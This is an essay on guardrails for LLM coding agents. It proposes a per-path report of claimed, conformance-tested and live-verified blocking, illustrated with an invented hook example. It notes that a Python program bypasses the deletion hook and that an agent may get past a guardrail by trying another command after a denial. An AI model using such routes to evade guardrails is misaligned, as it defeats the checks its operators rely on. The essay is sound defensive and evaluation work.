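A simple table can show a tool's limits next to its claims. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, June 2026) presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool that manages the instructions and permissions of coding agents. The paper includes a table with three columns: the claim, the evidence available today, and what the author does not claim.

The evidence for the tool's protective functions is a set of conformance tests in which Madatha deliberately introduced violations. According to the table's third column, these tests are not evidence of better outcomes, and Madatha leaves the effects on developers' work to future research. For an example of how one mechanism works, Madatha reports a sample size of one and claims no comparison with other tools.

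Madatha grades the paper's survey of public software projects in the same way. The finding that 10.1% of agent configuration files are exact copies across independent projects is graded "robust", while the finding that fewer than 1% declare limits on permissions is graded only "indicative" because the search program was fragile and found just 31 true cases.

Rel(AI)Build blocks dangerous commands through hooks in Claude Code and Cursor, so it depends on the same connections that failed in many of the documented cases. A separate entry for live blocking would show users whether these connections work, which the label "outcome superiority" in the third column does not.

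Millstone and colleagues divide their evidence into four kinds: what they prove about a formal model, what conformance tests show about the code, what they observe in the benchmark, and what they know only from the design of their production system. They also state which parts of the software the evidence covers. For example, they did not evaluate streamed responses, several kinds of MCP request, or the released proxy's optional connection for agents written in other languages.

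This division makes readers less likely to mistake a proof for an observation. But it is organised by study, and someone installing a guardrail needs to know about a particular path in a particular version.

### A report with one row per path

The following format is a proposal that combines these practices with the requirements for live testing. Each row describes one guardrail on one path and has these entries:

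- **Claimed:** whether the developer says the guardrail blocks the forbidden action on this path.
- **Conformance-tested:** whether the guardrail gives the right answer to sample requests for this path.
- **Live-verified:** whether a tester has seen it block the action in a running system.
- **Versions and date:** the guardrail, host and operating system tested, and when. The settings belong in an attached file.
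- **Actions let through:** how many forbidden actions took effect, out of how many attempts.
- **When broken:** what happened to the action under each deliberate fault.
- **False blocks:** how many permitted actions the guardrail stopped, out of how many attempts.
- **Tester:** who ran the live test, and whether they also developed or sold the guardrail.

A path counts as live-verified only if the forbidden action took effect with the guardrail off but not with it on, and the record shows that this guardrail stopped it.

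Suppose Ana publishes her hook and claims that it stops an agent from deleting folders outside the project. She names three paths: `rm` in the Bash tool, `rm` in a sub-agent, and a Python program. The numbers in her report are invented:

| Path | Claimed | Conformance-tested | Live-verified | Versions and date | Actions let through | When broken | False blocks | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
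| `rm` in the Bash tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claude Code 2.1.314, hook 1.4, Ubuntu 24.04; 3 Dec 2026 | 0 of 59 | Blocks, except when `jq` is missing | 1 of 40 | Ana, developer |
| `rm` in a sub-agent | Yes | Yes | Not tested | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Python program | Yes | No | Failed | Claude Code 2.1.314, hook 1.4, Ubuntu 24.04; 3 Dec 2026 | 5 of 5 | Not tested | Not tested | Ana, developer |

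The first two rows have the same conformance result because the script receives the same kind of command on both paths, but their entries in the live column differ. Claude Code should run Ana's hook in a sub-agent too, though she hasn't checked. The Python program fails because the hook's filter skips it.

Verified coverage is the number of live-verified paths divided by the number of claimed paths:

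```
conformance-tested:   2 of 3 paths  =  67%
live-verified:        1 of 3 paths  =  33%
```

A risk chart would show one filled square for "file deletion". Ana's report shows users that the hook must be combined with a sandbox to guard against Python programs. The sandbox would get its own row because it is a different guardrail.

The counts are more informative than a "yes". If the 59 attempts were independent and typical of what agents propose, they would support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. A guardrail that uses a model as a judge will usually let through some actions it should block, so its developer should set an acceptable failure rate before the test and publish the measured rate with the result.

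An outside tester could repeat a sample of the rows. Schemes such as AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, could require live-verified rows for the most dangerous actions. The AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, could record how many rows each developer publishes and who tested them. The entries would also need a common data format so that software could compare them. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) covers a related kind of record for instructions meant to constrain agents, but it is an early draft and not a standard.

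### When a row stops being valid

A live result describes a particular installation, so the developer should change "Yes" to "Needs retesting" if any of these things happens:

- Someone updates the guardrail, the host, the operating system or a helper program.
- Someone changes a setting that affects whether the host loads the guardrail, calls it or obeys it.
- For a guardrail that uses a model to judge actions, someone changes that model or its instructions.
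- Someone finds a way to carry out the forbidden action on the tested path.
- A set period has passed, such as 30 days. This catches changes that nobody announced, for example in a remote service.

Changing the agent's model invalidates only results from runs with a real model, so Ana's first row would still be valid if she used a scripted model.

According to Microsoft, an Agent Governance Toolkit conformance claim for version 1.0 of a specification remains valid for that version after a newer one appears. This makes sense because the old specification has not changed. The same rule would be misleading for claims about blocking, because an update to the host can disable a guardrail that still meets the specification.

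The old result should stay visible, with a note such as "last verified on Claude Code 2.1.314". If Ana deleted the row, a user could not tell a path that once worked from one that nobody had tested. NIST's list of historical cryptographic modules serves a similar purpose.

### Is this too expensive?

A developer who supports many hosts could need a table with thousands of rows. The adapter contract alone covers ten frameworks, and each would need a row for every combination of operating system, version and type of action.

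A useful report can start much smaller. The basic live test has four runs per framework, so testing ten frameworks would take 40 runs. With a scripted model, these would take a few minutes, and most of the effort would go into the ten test environments.

Projects with thousands of automated tests already have much of the infrastructure they need. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends running all tests, including end-to-end tests, after every code change and stopping a release if any fail. It suggests using mocks to test individual parts and real staging services for integration tests. A developer could run the basic live test after every code change and add deliberate faults and real models in a weekly run.

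"Not tested" is also an acceptable entry. A volunteer who maintains a small hook can start by live-testing one action that can't be undone, publish that row, and mark the others "not tested". This takes little work, and users can test the remaining paths that matter to them.

### Does it help attackers?

An attacker can learn from a row marked "Failed" where to try, which in Ana's case means using Python. But her users need the same row to know that they should add a sandbox. Without that row, they may trust the hook on a path where it does nothing.

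Secrecy about coverage often provides less protection than developers expect. Microsoft reports that outside researchers worked out the toolkit's blocked patterns by reading its source code. An agent may also get past a guardrail without an attacker's help by trying another command after a denial.

Publishing a working attack before a fix is available can cause harm, so a tester who finds one should first report it privately, as Weng and colleagues did with the mechanisms they triggered. Until the fix is ready, the developer can change the path's status to "Not verified" and withhold the exact command. This makes a failed path look untested, so it should have a deadline.

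A company can also share the report on its internal guardrails only with customers and auditors. Microsoft already lets developers of proprietary systems do something similar by sharing their conformance evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

### Can developers game the ratio?

Ana could raise her verified coverage from 33% to 50% without improving the hook. If she withdrew the claim about Python programs, one of the two remaining paths would be verified. Withdrawing the claim would be honest, but the higher figure would not mean that her users were safer.

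She could also divide the Bash path into four rows for different spellings of `rm`. With all four verified, and the other two paths unchanged, her coverage would be four in six, or 67%:

| Change to the report | Verified / claimed | Coverage | Change in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 | 33% | None |
| Withdraw the Python claim | 1 of 2 | 50% | None |
| Split the Bash row into four | 4 of 6 | 67% | None |

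One remedy is to have someone other than the guardrail's developer define the paths. For example, a host's developer could publish a list of every way the host can run a command or change a file, and each guardrail's report would have to include them all. Paths without a claim would stay in the table, marked "Not claimed", so in Ana's case, withdrawing the Python claim would leave a visible gap.

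Even with a fixed list, a developer could test only easy commands on each path, or stop testing after a lucky series of passes. If the developer publishes the commands and the planned number of runs, readers can see whether the commands were easy, and the developer is less likely to stop early. An outside tester can add variations the developer hasn't seen.

The ratio also gives every path the same weight. If an agent uses Bash for nearly all its deletions, verifying that path matters more than verifying two rare ones. But weighting paths by how often agents normally use them can mislead, because a block on the common path may push the agent toward a rare one. Users therefore learn more from the rows for the actions they fear most than from the percentage, which is not a sound basis for ranking tools.
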